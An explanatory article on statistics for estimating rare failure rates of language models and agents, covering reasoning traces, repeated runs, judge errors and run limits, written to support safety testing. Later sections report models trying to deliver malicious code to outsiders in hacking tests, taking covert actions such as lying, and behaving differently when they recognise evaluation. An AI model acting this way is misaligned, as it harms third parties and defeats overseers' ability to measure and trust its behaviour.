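# Estimating how often an AI model fails when the failure depends on hidden reasoning or a multi-step agent run

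## The probability being estimated and why it cannot be scored exactly

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling program uses these probabilities to draw one token at random. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore end differently, and whether the model fails on that prompt is partly a matter of chance. People who test a model before release want to know how likely it is to fail. People who investigate an incident also want to know this, because they have the logs of one bad run and need to find out whether such a failure is very rare or happens once in every few hundred runs.

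Very small failure probabilities matter because models are run so many times. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behavior with a probability of one in a million per message occurs about 2,500 times a day. Each failure can do more harm when the model works as an agent, issuing commands to tools, reading the results and continuing from there. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of a single unlucky run deleting a production database.

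A rollout is one complete, fresh run of the model or agent. The failure event is the set of outcomes that count as failure, and a judge (a program, another model or a person applying a stated rule) decides whether a rollout falls in that set. The failure probability is the total probability of all outcomes in the set. Anyone with the model can compute this probability for a short fixed output without sampling. The exact computation is infeasible for an agent or a model that reasons at length before it answers, so the probability has to be estimated.

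### Scoring one fixed text

Suppose a model has to name the table that a maintenance script should remove, and the output of concern is "drop orders". This output is three tokens long, counting the end marker. The model gives "drop" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "orders" a probability of 0.02 after "drop", and the end marker a probability of 0.9 after "drop orders". The probability of exactly this output is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.009, or nine runs in a thousand.

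The same multiplication works for a text of any length. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the output $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is conditioned on all the earlier tokens, so the formula does not assume that tokens are independent. One pass of the model over the finished text gives every factor. This method, called exact scoring, takes little compute and has no sampling error.

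The factors must match the sampler the product uses. Many samplers keep only the most likely tokens at each step and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. If the sampler drops "orders", the probability of the whole text is zero, even though the token's probability in the raw network output was 0.02. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also changes the factors.

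A bigger limitation is that more than one text usually counts as the failure. For example, "drop table orders" and "delete orders" would do the same damage. A tester can score each failing text and add up the results if the list is short, but no such list exists when the failure is "a harmful reply, according to the judge". One workaround is to score a single handcrafted bad reply as a stand-in for all of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say that an earlier forecasting method by Jones and colleagues (2025) did this, and they regard it as a weakness. The score of one bad reply is at best a lower bound on the probability of all bad replies, and may be far below it.

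### Putting a reasoning trace in between

Reasoning models generate a stretch of working text before the final answer. This reasoning trace, written $z$ below, is itself a sampled output, and it often stays hidden from users and investigators. The answer depends on it. As *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) puts it, each trace induces its own distribution over answers, so the answer probabilities that a user faces are an average over traces:

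$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write out the same sum for a different purpose, training models to reason better. They call it intractable because it runs over all possible traces. For any single trace, exact scoring can compute both factors on the right. To get the probability of a failure event $F$ instead of one answer, we replace $p(y\mid x,z)$ with $p(F\mid x,z)$, the chance of failure after that trace.

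Here is a small case with the sum already done. An agent has the job of cleaning up a database. In 99% of runs it plans carefully, and then deletes the wrong table with probability 0.0001. In the other 1% it plans a shortcut, and then deletes the wrong table with probability 0.3. Over all runs, the failure probability is

$$0.99\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.3=0.000099+0.003=0.003099,$$

about one run in 323. The shortcut plan turns up in one run out of a hundred and accounts for 97% of the failures. Someone who read a few dozen traces could easily see only careful plans, and would then put the risk about thirty times too low.

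The example is easy because it sorts all traces into two groups and gives the size of each. With a real model, the "careful" and "shortcut" groups each contain an enormous number of differently worded traces. Nobody knows the sizes of the groups beforehand, or even whether these are the two groups that matter.

### From one answer to an agent's run

An agent's run has more in it than a trace and an answer. The model reasons and acts, something outside the model responds, and the model reasons again with the response in view. The full record, in order, is the trajectory $\tau$. Let $z_t$ and $a_t$ be the reasoning and the action at step $t$, let $o_t$ be what the environment does in return, and let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, including the current state of the environment. Then

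$$P(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\underbrace{p(z_t,a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{model}}\;\underbrace{e(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

The model factors are ordinary token probabilities that depend only on the part of $h_t$ in the model's input, so anyone with the weights can score them. The environment factors are the chances that a query times out, that a web page shows a certain text, or that a user replies in a certain way. Angell and colleagues factor a multi-turn conversation similarly, with a separate term for the user, and suggest approximating that term with a simulated user. The same kind of term can cover tools, files and other programs.

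Some environment factors are trivial to compute. A query against a frozen copy of a database returns the same rows every time, so its factor is one for that result and zero for any other. For a live system with other users, the factor has no known formula. The agent's marginal failure probability is the sum of $P(\tau\mid x)$ over every trajectory in the failure event, and each term includes all of these factors.

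### Three separate obstacles

The sum has far too many terms to compute exactly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues count the possible outputs of GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Even at a length of ten tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sequences.

That count somewhat overstates the problem, since almost all of those sequences are gibberish with almost no probability. Entropy is a better measure because it describes how spread out a random choice is. Raising $e$ to the entropy (in units called nats) gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) applies this to whole outputs. It also uses a result that, for long outputs, the negative log-probability per token of a sampled text is close to the average entropy per token along it. If a trace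 has 2,000 tokens at 0.5 nats per token, which is like choosing among 1.65 equally likely tokens each time, the total is 1,000 nats. There are then in effect $e^{1000}$ traces, roughly 10<sup>434</sup>, and a typical one has a probability near $e^{-1000}$. A list of a billion such traces would cover about 10<sup>−425</sup> of the total probability.

The figure of 0.5 is illustrative and may be too high. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated on competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for 20% of them. That 20% alone brings the average to at least 0.134 nats. At that value, a 2,000-token trace would still have a typical probability of about 10<sup>−117</sup>, so the conclusion still holds. A length of 2,000 tokens is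 also near the low end of the average response lengths in the same paper, which ranged from about 1,450 to 12,200 tokens for the trained models, depending on the model and the test.

The failure is far more probable than any one trace that leads to it, because there are an enormous number of such traces. In the database example, the chance of failure is about 0.003 even if each of these traces has a probability of around 10<sup>−434</sup>.

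Hidden traces prevent exact scoring for a different reason. To score an action that an agent took in an incident, an investigator needs the model's full input at that moment, which includes the trace. Without the trace, the investigator cannot compute $p(y\mid x,z)$, however short the action. A summary of the trace is not a substitute, because the model will give different probabilities with a different input. This obstacle may affect only outside investigators, since the developer may hold every trace they lack.

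The environment is also a problem, because a tester can often sample its responses but can seldom calculate their exact probabilities. Suppose the cleanup agent asks which tables are unused, the query times out, and the agent guesses. A tester can send the query a thousand times to estimate how often it times out. But the formula for $P(\tau\mid x)$ needs the probability of getting the specific error message in the log at the specific moment it appeared, which the timeout rate doesn't provide.

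Removing one obstacle can leave others in place. A developer with the weights and all the traces still faces the sum and the live database. If a model answers without reasoning and is tested in a sealed environment, only the sum remains. The missing environment formula does not affect the most common method, running the agent and counting failures, because counting does not use it.

### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

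The marginal failure probability is the chance of failure given only the starting situation, averaged over all traces, tool results and other events. In the database example it is 0.003099. A developer deciding whether to release the agent needs this number because no one chooses which plan the agent will produce after release.

The failure probability given one trace, $p(F\mid x,z)$, holds the reasoning fixed. It is 0.0001 after a careful plan and 0.3 after a shortcut. Investigators are especially likely to confuse it with the marginal, because they see only the one trace from an incident, and traces from incidents are not typical. Here the trace behind a failure would nearly always be a shortcut, and reporting 0.3 as the agent's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of almost 100. The 0.3 is still useful, because it measures how likely the agent was to fail once it had made that plan.

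The prefix failure probability is more general. A prefix is the part of a trace or trajectory up to some point, which may be the middle of a sentence or the tenth tool call, and this is the chance that a run which has got that far will end in failure. Liu and colleagues call it the prefix value function. For a model that generates text on its own, Yang, Mittal and colleagues write it as a recursion: the value at a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the probability of each token,

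$$g(y_{1:\ell})=\sum_{u}p(u\mid y_{1:\ell})\,g(y_{1:\ell}u),$$

where $u$ runs over the vocabulary and $g$ is one or zero once the output is complete, according to the judge. Before the first token, $g$ is the marginal failure probability. In the example it starts at 0.003099, moves to 0.0001 or 0.3 once the plan is finished, and ends at zero or one. Working it out exactly means adding up every continuation, so it is no easier to compute than the marginal. For an agent, the prefix also has to include the state of the environment. The same logged text can go with a database in which the wrong table is still protected or with one in which it is not, and the chance of failure differs accordingly.

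The last quantity is the probability of the failing answer when the model skips its reasoning. A tester gives the model the prompt, forces it to answer at once, and scores the failing answer in a single pass. The score is quick to compute and exact, but it measures the wrong quantity, which is why Zhou and colleagues keep this "non-thinking" probability separate from the marginal. It describes the model in a situation that rarely arises in use, and it can be higher or lower than the marginal. The failure rates in the database example do not determine it. An agent with those rates might delete the wrong table half the time when it has to act without a plan, or it might never do so.

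### Where estimation from the weights began

Current work on tiny failure probabilities in language models goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Wu and Hilton studied a much simpler setting than an agent. They used transformers (the standard language model architecture) with one, two or four layers, and always chose the most likely next token, which made the model deterministic. Only the input was random, and they drew it token by token from one of eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. The model "failed" if its next token was one particular target token. It produced only that one token, without any reasoning beforehand.

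The targets had true probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, measured by brute force on 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 2<sup>16</sup> (about 65,000) model calls, too few for most of the targets to appear even once under plain sampling. One family of methods drew inputs from a distribution that made the target more common, then corrected for the change. The other fitted a probability distribution to values inside the network and extrapolated into its tail. Both families were more accurate than plain sampling, and the first was the more accurate of the two.

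Wu and Hilton nonetheless stayed interested in the second family because it does not require finding an input that makes the model fail. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating how often that hash comes up is easy if we treat the output as random.

If the danger were a single output token, a filter could block it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post that accompanies the paper, acknowledges that the behaviors of real concern involve long generation or interaction with the outside world, such as carrying out a plan. In principle, the definition covers these behaviors. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) remarked that a model's random draws can be treated as extra bits of input, which would make a sampled reasoning trace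 part of a random input. The estimation methods are harder to extend. The two more accurate ones rely on gradients that show how swapping an input token would change one output score, and there is no ordinary gradient through thousands of sampled tokens, let alone through a database. Asked about interactive failures, Hilton agreed that practical use would have to cover sampled generation and calls to tools such as Python. By then the group had turned to theory, working on simple networks with random weights.

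Others have since continued the empirical work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still considers a single target token and probabilities of 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>. It adds a scoring rule for comparing methods and an estimator that breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones.

Three other papers from 2026 hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the output, which is what matters here. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a safety-trained model. It gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. They estimate the probability of a harmful reply by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also sample from an altered model, and test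 on events with probabilities as low as 10<sup>−9</sup> in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and copy the partial outputs that look most likely to end in failure. They test on a 33-million-parameter story generator and on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

None of the three papers tests a reasoning model or an agent with tools. Angell and colleagues say they left out reasoning and multi-turn use because they lacked the computing power, and they give formulas for both as future work. The accuracy figures for these methods therefore come from fairly small models without long traces, and may not carry over to a 10,000-token trace.

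### What each level of access allows

All of these experiments used models whose weights the researchers could run themselves, and several of the methods require this strong form of access.

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Score any trace, action or answer; read the network's internal values; build altered versions that fail more often | The sum over all traces, and the environment factors |
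| Token probabilities | Score a chosen answer after a known trace, if the interface accepts text that the tester supplies | Internal values and altered versions |
| Visible traces only | Sort sampled traces into groups, such as careful and shortcut, and count failures in each | Exact scores of any kind |
| Final answers only | Run the system repeatedly and count failures | Any direct view of which reasoning led to them |

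The condition in the second row matters in practice because a tester cannot score a failure the model did not sample if the interface returns probabilities only for sampled tokens. To restart the model partway through a trace, the tester also needs separate permission to prefill, which means supplying the beginning of an output and letting the model continue. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, but they say future versions might work with weaker access, consisting of prefilling and output probabilities.

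The first row applies to a developer testing its own model. It also applies to an outsider studying a model with downloadable weights, provided that the incident involved the same weights and sampling settings. For a model behind a company's interface, the row depends on what that product returns, which an investigator has to establish for the exact model version before choosing a method. An agent's log may also contain more than the interface returns, since it often includes the commands the agent issued and the results it received, even when it leaves out the reasoning.

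Counting failures over repeated runs is possible in every row, as long as the tester can still run the system and has a safe copy of the environment to run it in. This method doesn't require weights, traces or a formula for the database, but its drawback is the number of runs it needs.

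## Running the whole agent many times and counting failures

To estimate a failure probability by counting, a tester runs the agent $n$ times from the same starting situation, passes every finished run to the judge, and divides the number of failures by $n$. Statisticians call this naive Monte Carlo estimation. It needs so few assumptions that researchers use it to check methods that use less compute.

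### Why the count is correct on average

Let $X_i$ equal one if rollout $i$ ends in failure and zero if it does not. The estimate is the average of these values, and the expected value of each one is the marginal failure probability $p$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[X_i]=\sum_{\tau\in F}P(\tau\mid x)=p.$$

The sum on the right has too many terms to compute. Counting failures avoids computing it because every rollout is a draw from $P(\tau\mid x)$. The sampler picks tokens with the model's own probabilities, and the database times out as often as it really does, so each trajectory turns up with the right frequency even though nobody knows that frequency. In the database example, the agent will plan the shortcut in 1% of runs whether or not anyone can see the plan, so a tester who sees only the outcomes gets the same estimate as one who can read every trace.

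Counting failures gives the correct rate on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. A batch of 300 runs of the cleanup agent contains 0.93 failures on average, yet 39% of such batches contain none, since $(1-0.003099)^{300}=0.394$, and the estimate is then zero. Another 24% contain two or more failures, so the estimate is more than twice the true rate.

### How many runs it takes

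If the runs are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error, $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. For the cleanup agent, a relative error of 10% requires 32,168 runs, about 100 of which will fail. For any rare failure, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so 100 failures give 10% and 10,000 give 1%. If one run takes ten minutes, 32,168 runs take 223 days on one machine, or a little over two days on a hundred.

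The tester doesn't know $p$, so the usual practice is to substitute the estimate $\hat p$ into the variance formula. This is unreliable when failures are rare. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the formula gives a standard error of zero when every run has the same outcome, even though the true probability need not be zero or one.

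The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by working from the binomial distribution directly. After $c$ failures in $n$ runs, the lower end is the failure rate $p_L$ at which $c$ or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which $c$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\sum_{j=c}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

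Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of intervals built this way contain it. Three failures in 1,000 runs give an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0087, and the upper end is 14 times the lower one. Ten failures in 10,000 runs, a case that Angell and colleagues work out, give 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Their footnote prints the upper end as 0.00018, which is a slip in the exponent.)

After zero failures only the upper end is of interest, so testers usually put the whole 5% there. Solving $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$ gives

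$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean batch of 300 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%, because if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one batch in twenty would come out clean. The bound is correct but weak for the cleanup agent, which deletes the wrong table about once in every 323 runs (0.31%). It also assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance and ran only one batch. Someone who repeats batches of 300 until one comes out clean will need two or three attempts on average with this agent.

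| True failure rate | Chance that 300 runs show no failure | Runs for a 10% relative error | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.003099 (the cleanup agent) | 39% | 32,168 | 966 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 99,900 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | about 100 million | about 3 million |

Showing that a failure rate is below some level takes about 33 times fewer runs than measuring a rate at that level to within 10%. A developer who only has to meet a limit therefore needs far fewer runs, provided that the agent's true rate is well below the limit.

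### What 10,000 samples per request turned up

The 10,000-sample test of Llama-3.1-8B by Angell and colleagues was a count of this kind, for single chat replies. They ran the same test on four other models. The 313 harmful requests came from a public test set called StrongREJECT, with no added tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1.0, which produced 3.13 million replies per model. A judge model gave each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, each model also answered once by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token.

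| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The table shows that harmful replies are possible for most of these requests on three of the five models, and that a single greedy reply reveals almost none of this on two of those three. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the chance that it gives a harmful reply, because a request with only a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer per reply still produces at least one in 63% of such experiments. The greedy column isn't a per-reply probability either, because greedy decoding gives one fixed reply per request and users normally get sampled ones.

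Rankings of models based on small samples can also be wrong. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, Llama had given harmful replies to more.

Hardly anyone can do 10,000 full agent runs for every starting situation. Angell and colleagues went on to sample from a more failure-prone model, which lowers the number of samples needed for chat replies. With an agent, unlike a chat prompt, the tester also has to choose the environment for each run.

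### What to hold fixed and what to redraw

A count of failures estimates the failure rate for the distribution that the runs came from. The tester should therefore keep the same whatever will stay the same in the release, such as the model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings, and vary whatever will vary between real uses, at realistic frequencies. If the tester holds anything else constant, the estimate applies only under that condition. For example, a count from runs on one copy of one database estimates the failure rate for that database only.

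Each run also has to start from the same clean state, or the runs will not be independent. If the cleanup agent deletes the wrong table in one run and nobody restores it, the agent cannot delete it in the next. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a sandbox called Thinkingbox for office tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. It restores the starting database and opens a separate tool session for each attempt, so attempts share no database rows, cached results or side effects.

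Tool results need particular care because a sealed copy of a system is more reliable than the real one. If the cleanup agent guesses mostly after a timeout, a test on a local copy of the database that never times out would miss most of the failures. The copy should time out as often as the live database does, and in bursts if that is how real timeouts occur during an outage.

When real tools are too dangerous to use, a second model can make up the tool results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real outsiders during a test of its hacking ability. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up study, which placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises where no command reached a real system. The resulting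 counts give unbiased estimates of how often a model fails when working with that simulator, but how far they apply to real systems depends on how realistic the simulator is.

The same goes for simulated users. In Thinkingbox, another program plays a user who makes a fixed opening request and gives more facts when the agent asks. This user always cooperates and never changes goals. If an agent fails only with users who contradict themselves halfway through, no number of runs with this simulated user will reveal the failure.

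Testers can easily hold timing fixed by accident. If they do all the runs on one quiet night, they test only one level of network delay and one set of background jobs. Spreading the runs over different times, or deliberately varying the delays, is better. Live web pages change between runs in ways the tester does not control, and the agent itself may change them. Saved copies solve that, but a single copy is only one sample of the pages the agent might meet, so the tester needs copies from many different days.

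The wording of a task can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would reply harmfully with a probability of about 10<sup>−7</sup>, but for the worst paraphrase the estimate was 0.28. A tester who uses only one wording could therefore misjudge the failure rate for other wordings by a factor of millions.

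An investigator has a narrower task than a developer, because the investigator only needs to estimate how likely the failure was in the environment where it happened. If the logs allow it, it makes sense to rebuild that environment and rerun the agent, varying only the model's sampling and the events that were random at the time.

### Many environments or many runs in each

Setting up a new environment usually takes more work than running the agent again in an existing one, so testers tend to build a few environments and run the agent many times in each. Runs in the same environment share whatever makes it easy or hard, so they provide less information about how often the agent fails than the same number of runs in separate environments.

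Let $p(E)$ be the failure probability in environment $E$. Two variances matter. The first, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of $p(E)$ between environments. The other is the average variance of a single run within an environment, $\sigma_w^2=\mathbb{E}[p(E)(1-p(E))]$. If the tester draws $m$ environments at random and does $k$ runs in each, the average failure rate has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}.$$

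Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for agent tests by splitting the variance into two parts. The first part, $\sigma_b^2/m$, comes from the choice of the $m$ environments and would remain even if the $p(E)$ of each chosen environment were known exactly. The second part comes from chance within the $mk$ runs, and only this part shrinks as $k$ grows. With one run per environment, the formula reduces to the binomial variance, because $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2=p(1-p)$.

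As an example, suppose that 10% of environments make the agent fail at a rate of 0.1, and that it never fails in the others. The overall failure rate is 0.01. The variances are

$$\sigma_b^2=0.1\times0.1^2-0.01^2=0.0009,\qquad \sigma_w^2=0.1\times0.1\times0.9=0.009.$$

With 20 environments and 50 runs in each, the variance of the estimate is 0.0009/20 + 0.009/1,000 = 0.000054. With 1,000 environments and one run in each, it is 0.0099/1,000 = 0.0000099. Both designs use 1,000 runs, but the first has about 5.5 times the variance, so its estimate is only as precise as one from about 183 independent runs.

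The effect on the zero-failure bound is worse. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 environments is bad, in which case none of the 1,000 runs fails. A tester who treats the runs as independent will then report an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. To get a valid bound, the tester can count environments instead of runs. If none of the 20 environments has a failure, the upper bound is 14% on the share of environments in which 50 runs would produce at least one failure. The failure rate of a single run cannot be higher than that share.

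Success rates differ widely between tasks in real agent tests. Li and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 twenty times on each of 507 tasks. It succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. If every task had the same 66.5% success rate, it would complete only about 0.03% of tasks all twenty times, so most of the variation must lie between tasks.

Ignoring this makes an estimate look much more precise than it is. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 tasks had success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with 20 runs on each task. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025. As they added runs to the same 20 tasks, the incorrect figure kept falling while the correct one levelled off. A simple way to avoid the mistake is to compute one failure rate per environment, take the variance of those rates, and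 divide it by $m$. This gives the correct squared standard error without separate estimates of $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$.

The between-environment term applies only when the question concerns environments that the tester did not try. An investigator with one known environment, or a developer interested only in a fixed list of tasks, can make the error as small as they like by running the agent more times. The formula also assumes that the tester drew the environments at random. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts will not correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

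Repeated runs can still be worth doing when environments are expensive. If a new environment costs $C_E$ and a run costs $C_R$, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{C_E}{C_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the example, $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ is 10. If an environment costs ten times as much as a run, it is best to do ten runs in each environment. If the two cost the same, about three runs in each is best.

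The AISI study shows how much the choice matters. In its 100 scenarios, with five runs in each, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points if all scenarios are alike and 4.9 points if each scenario always has the same outcome. Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, three per scenario. The upper bound on its rate is 1% if the 300 runs are treated as independent and 3% if only scenarios are counted. The 3% bound is safer, at least for scenarios like those the study generated.

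More runs and more environments reduce only the random error, not the errors caused by a judge that misclassifies runs, a limit that stops runs early, or a test that the model recognizes as a test.

### Judge errors

Let $\alpha$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that it marks as failures, and let $\beta$ be the share of real failures that it misses. The count then converges to

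$$q=(1-\beta)\,p+\alpha\,(1-p)$$

instead of $p$. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and no misses, the cleanup agent's rate of 0.0031 appears as 0.0041, and about a quarter of the reported failures are spurious. For a failure with a true probability of one in a million, the same judge would report about one in a thousand.

When failures are rare, a judge's misses distort the estimated failure rate less than its false positives do. A judge that overlooks 20% of real failures lowers the estimate by 20%, whether failures are common or rare. False positives add a fixed amount, which can be much larger than the true failure rate.

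A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $p$, but measuring $\alpha$ precisely enough takes a lot of work. To correct the cleanup agent's rate to within 10%, the tester needs to know a false-positive rate of 0.001 to within about 0.0003, which takes around 11,000 runs that someone has confirmed to be harmless. Having a person check every run the judge flags is much easier. The judge would flag about 132 of 32,168 runs, of which 100 would be real failures and 32 spurious. If the person makes no mistakes, this check removes the false positives, but it does not find failures the judge missed.

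To measure how often a judge misses failures, the tester needs failures that were found without the judge. AISI has an AI monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. After revising the monitor several times to reduce false positives, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the cheating rates it gets from the monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. The measured miss rate may also be too low, since people are more likely to find the obvious examples.

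"At least once" results are especially sensitive to false positives. If Angell and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful reply even if none had. In their table, Olmo-3-7B had a flagged reply for only 17.9% of requests, so if the judge makes mistakes equally often on all five models, false positives can account for at most 17.9 of the 74.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. That assumption may not hold, because models word their refusals differently.

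A program can detect some failures without such a judge. For example, it can compare the list of tables before and after a run to establish with near certainty whether the agent deleted the wrong one. Thinkingbox checks the final state of its databases this way and also looks for changes the agent should not have made.

### Runs that hit a limit

Every test has a limit on steps, tokens or time. If a run reaches that limit without failing, the tester cannot know whether it would have failed later. Counting such runs as safe gives the probability of failing within the limit, which may be lower than the probability in real use. If failure means not finishing the task, the limit instead raises the estimate.

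In an extreme case from the AISI study, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of its runs, but 153 of the 200 runs reached the model's context limit of one million tokens. If nothing else is known about how those runs would have continued, the rate without a limit could be anywhere from 8% to at least 76%. Järviniemi and colleagues say that longer runs might well have given higher rates. Only 6 of 500 runs with Opus 5 reached the limit, so its rate of 1% does not have this problem.

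Limits matter most for failures that take a long time to bring about. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on hacking tasks, where the event being counted is success. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only once the limit reached 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. In a larger exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI would have estimated the probability of these successes as zero, however many times it repeated the test.

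If the released product will stop at the same limit, the limit causes no error, because it is part of the system. Otherwise the tester should report unfinished runs separately. With $c$ failures and $u$ unfinished runs out of $n$, the observed failure rate without the limit would have been between $c/n$ and $(c+u)/n$. If that range is too wide to be useful, the tester has to allow longer runs.

### Tests that the model recognizes as tests

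If a model behaves differently when something in its input suggests a test, the count accurately estimates how often it fails in tests, but not necessarily in real use. Models now recognize tests very often. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news story on the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

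Suppose the cleanup agent recognizes 96% of test runs as tests and is careful enough never to fail in those, but fails at its usual rate of 0.0031 in the other 4%. The measured failure rate then converges to 0.00012, which is 25 times too low for real use. Even a million runs would not correct this error, though they would make the estimate very precise.

The 96% does not show that behavior changed. Testing that takes a separate experiment, like the one OpenAI and Apollo Research ran in 2025 on models that showed their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models took more covert actions, such as lying or breaking rules in secret, when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this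 is good evidence that recognizing a test affected the models' behavior.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar real cases from logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

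Models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where their reasoning identified the true aim, which was to heed warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the input. Models that made this mistake would presumably treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

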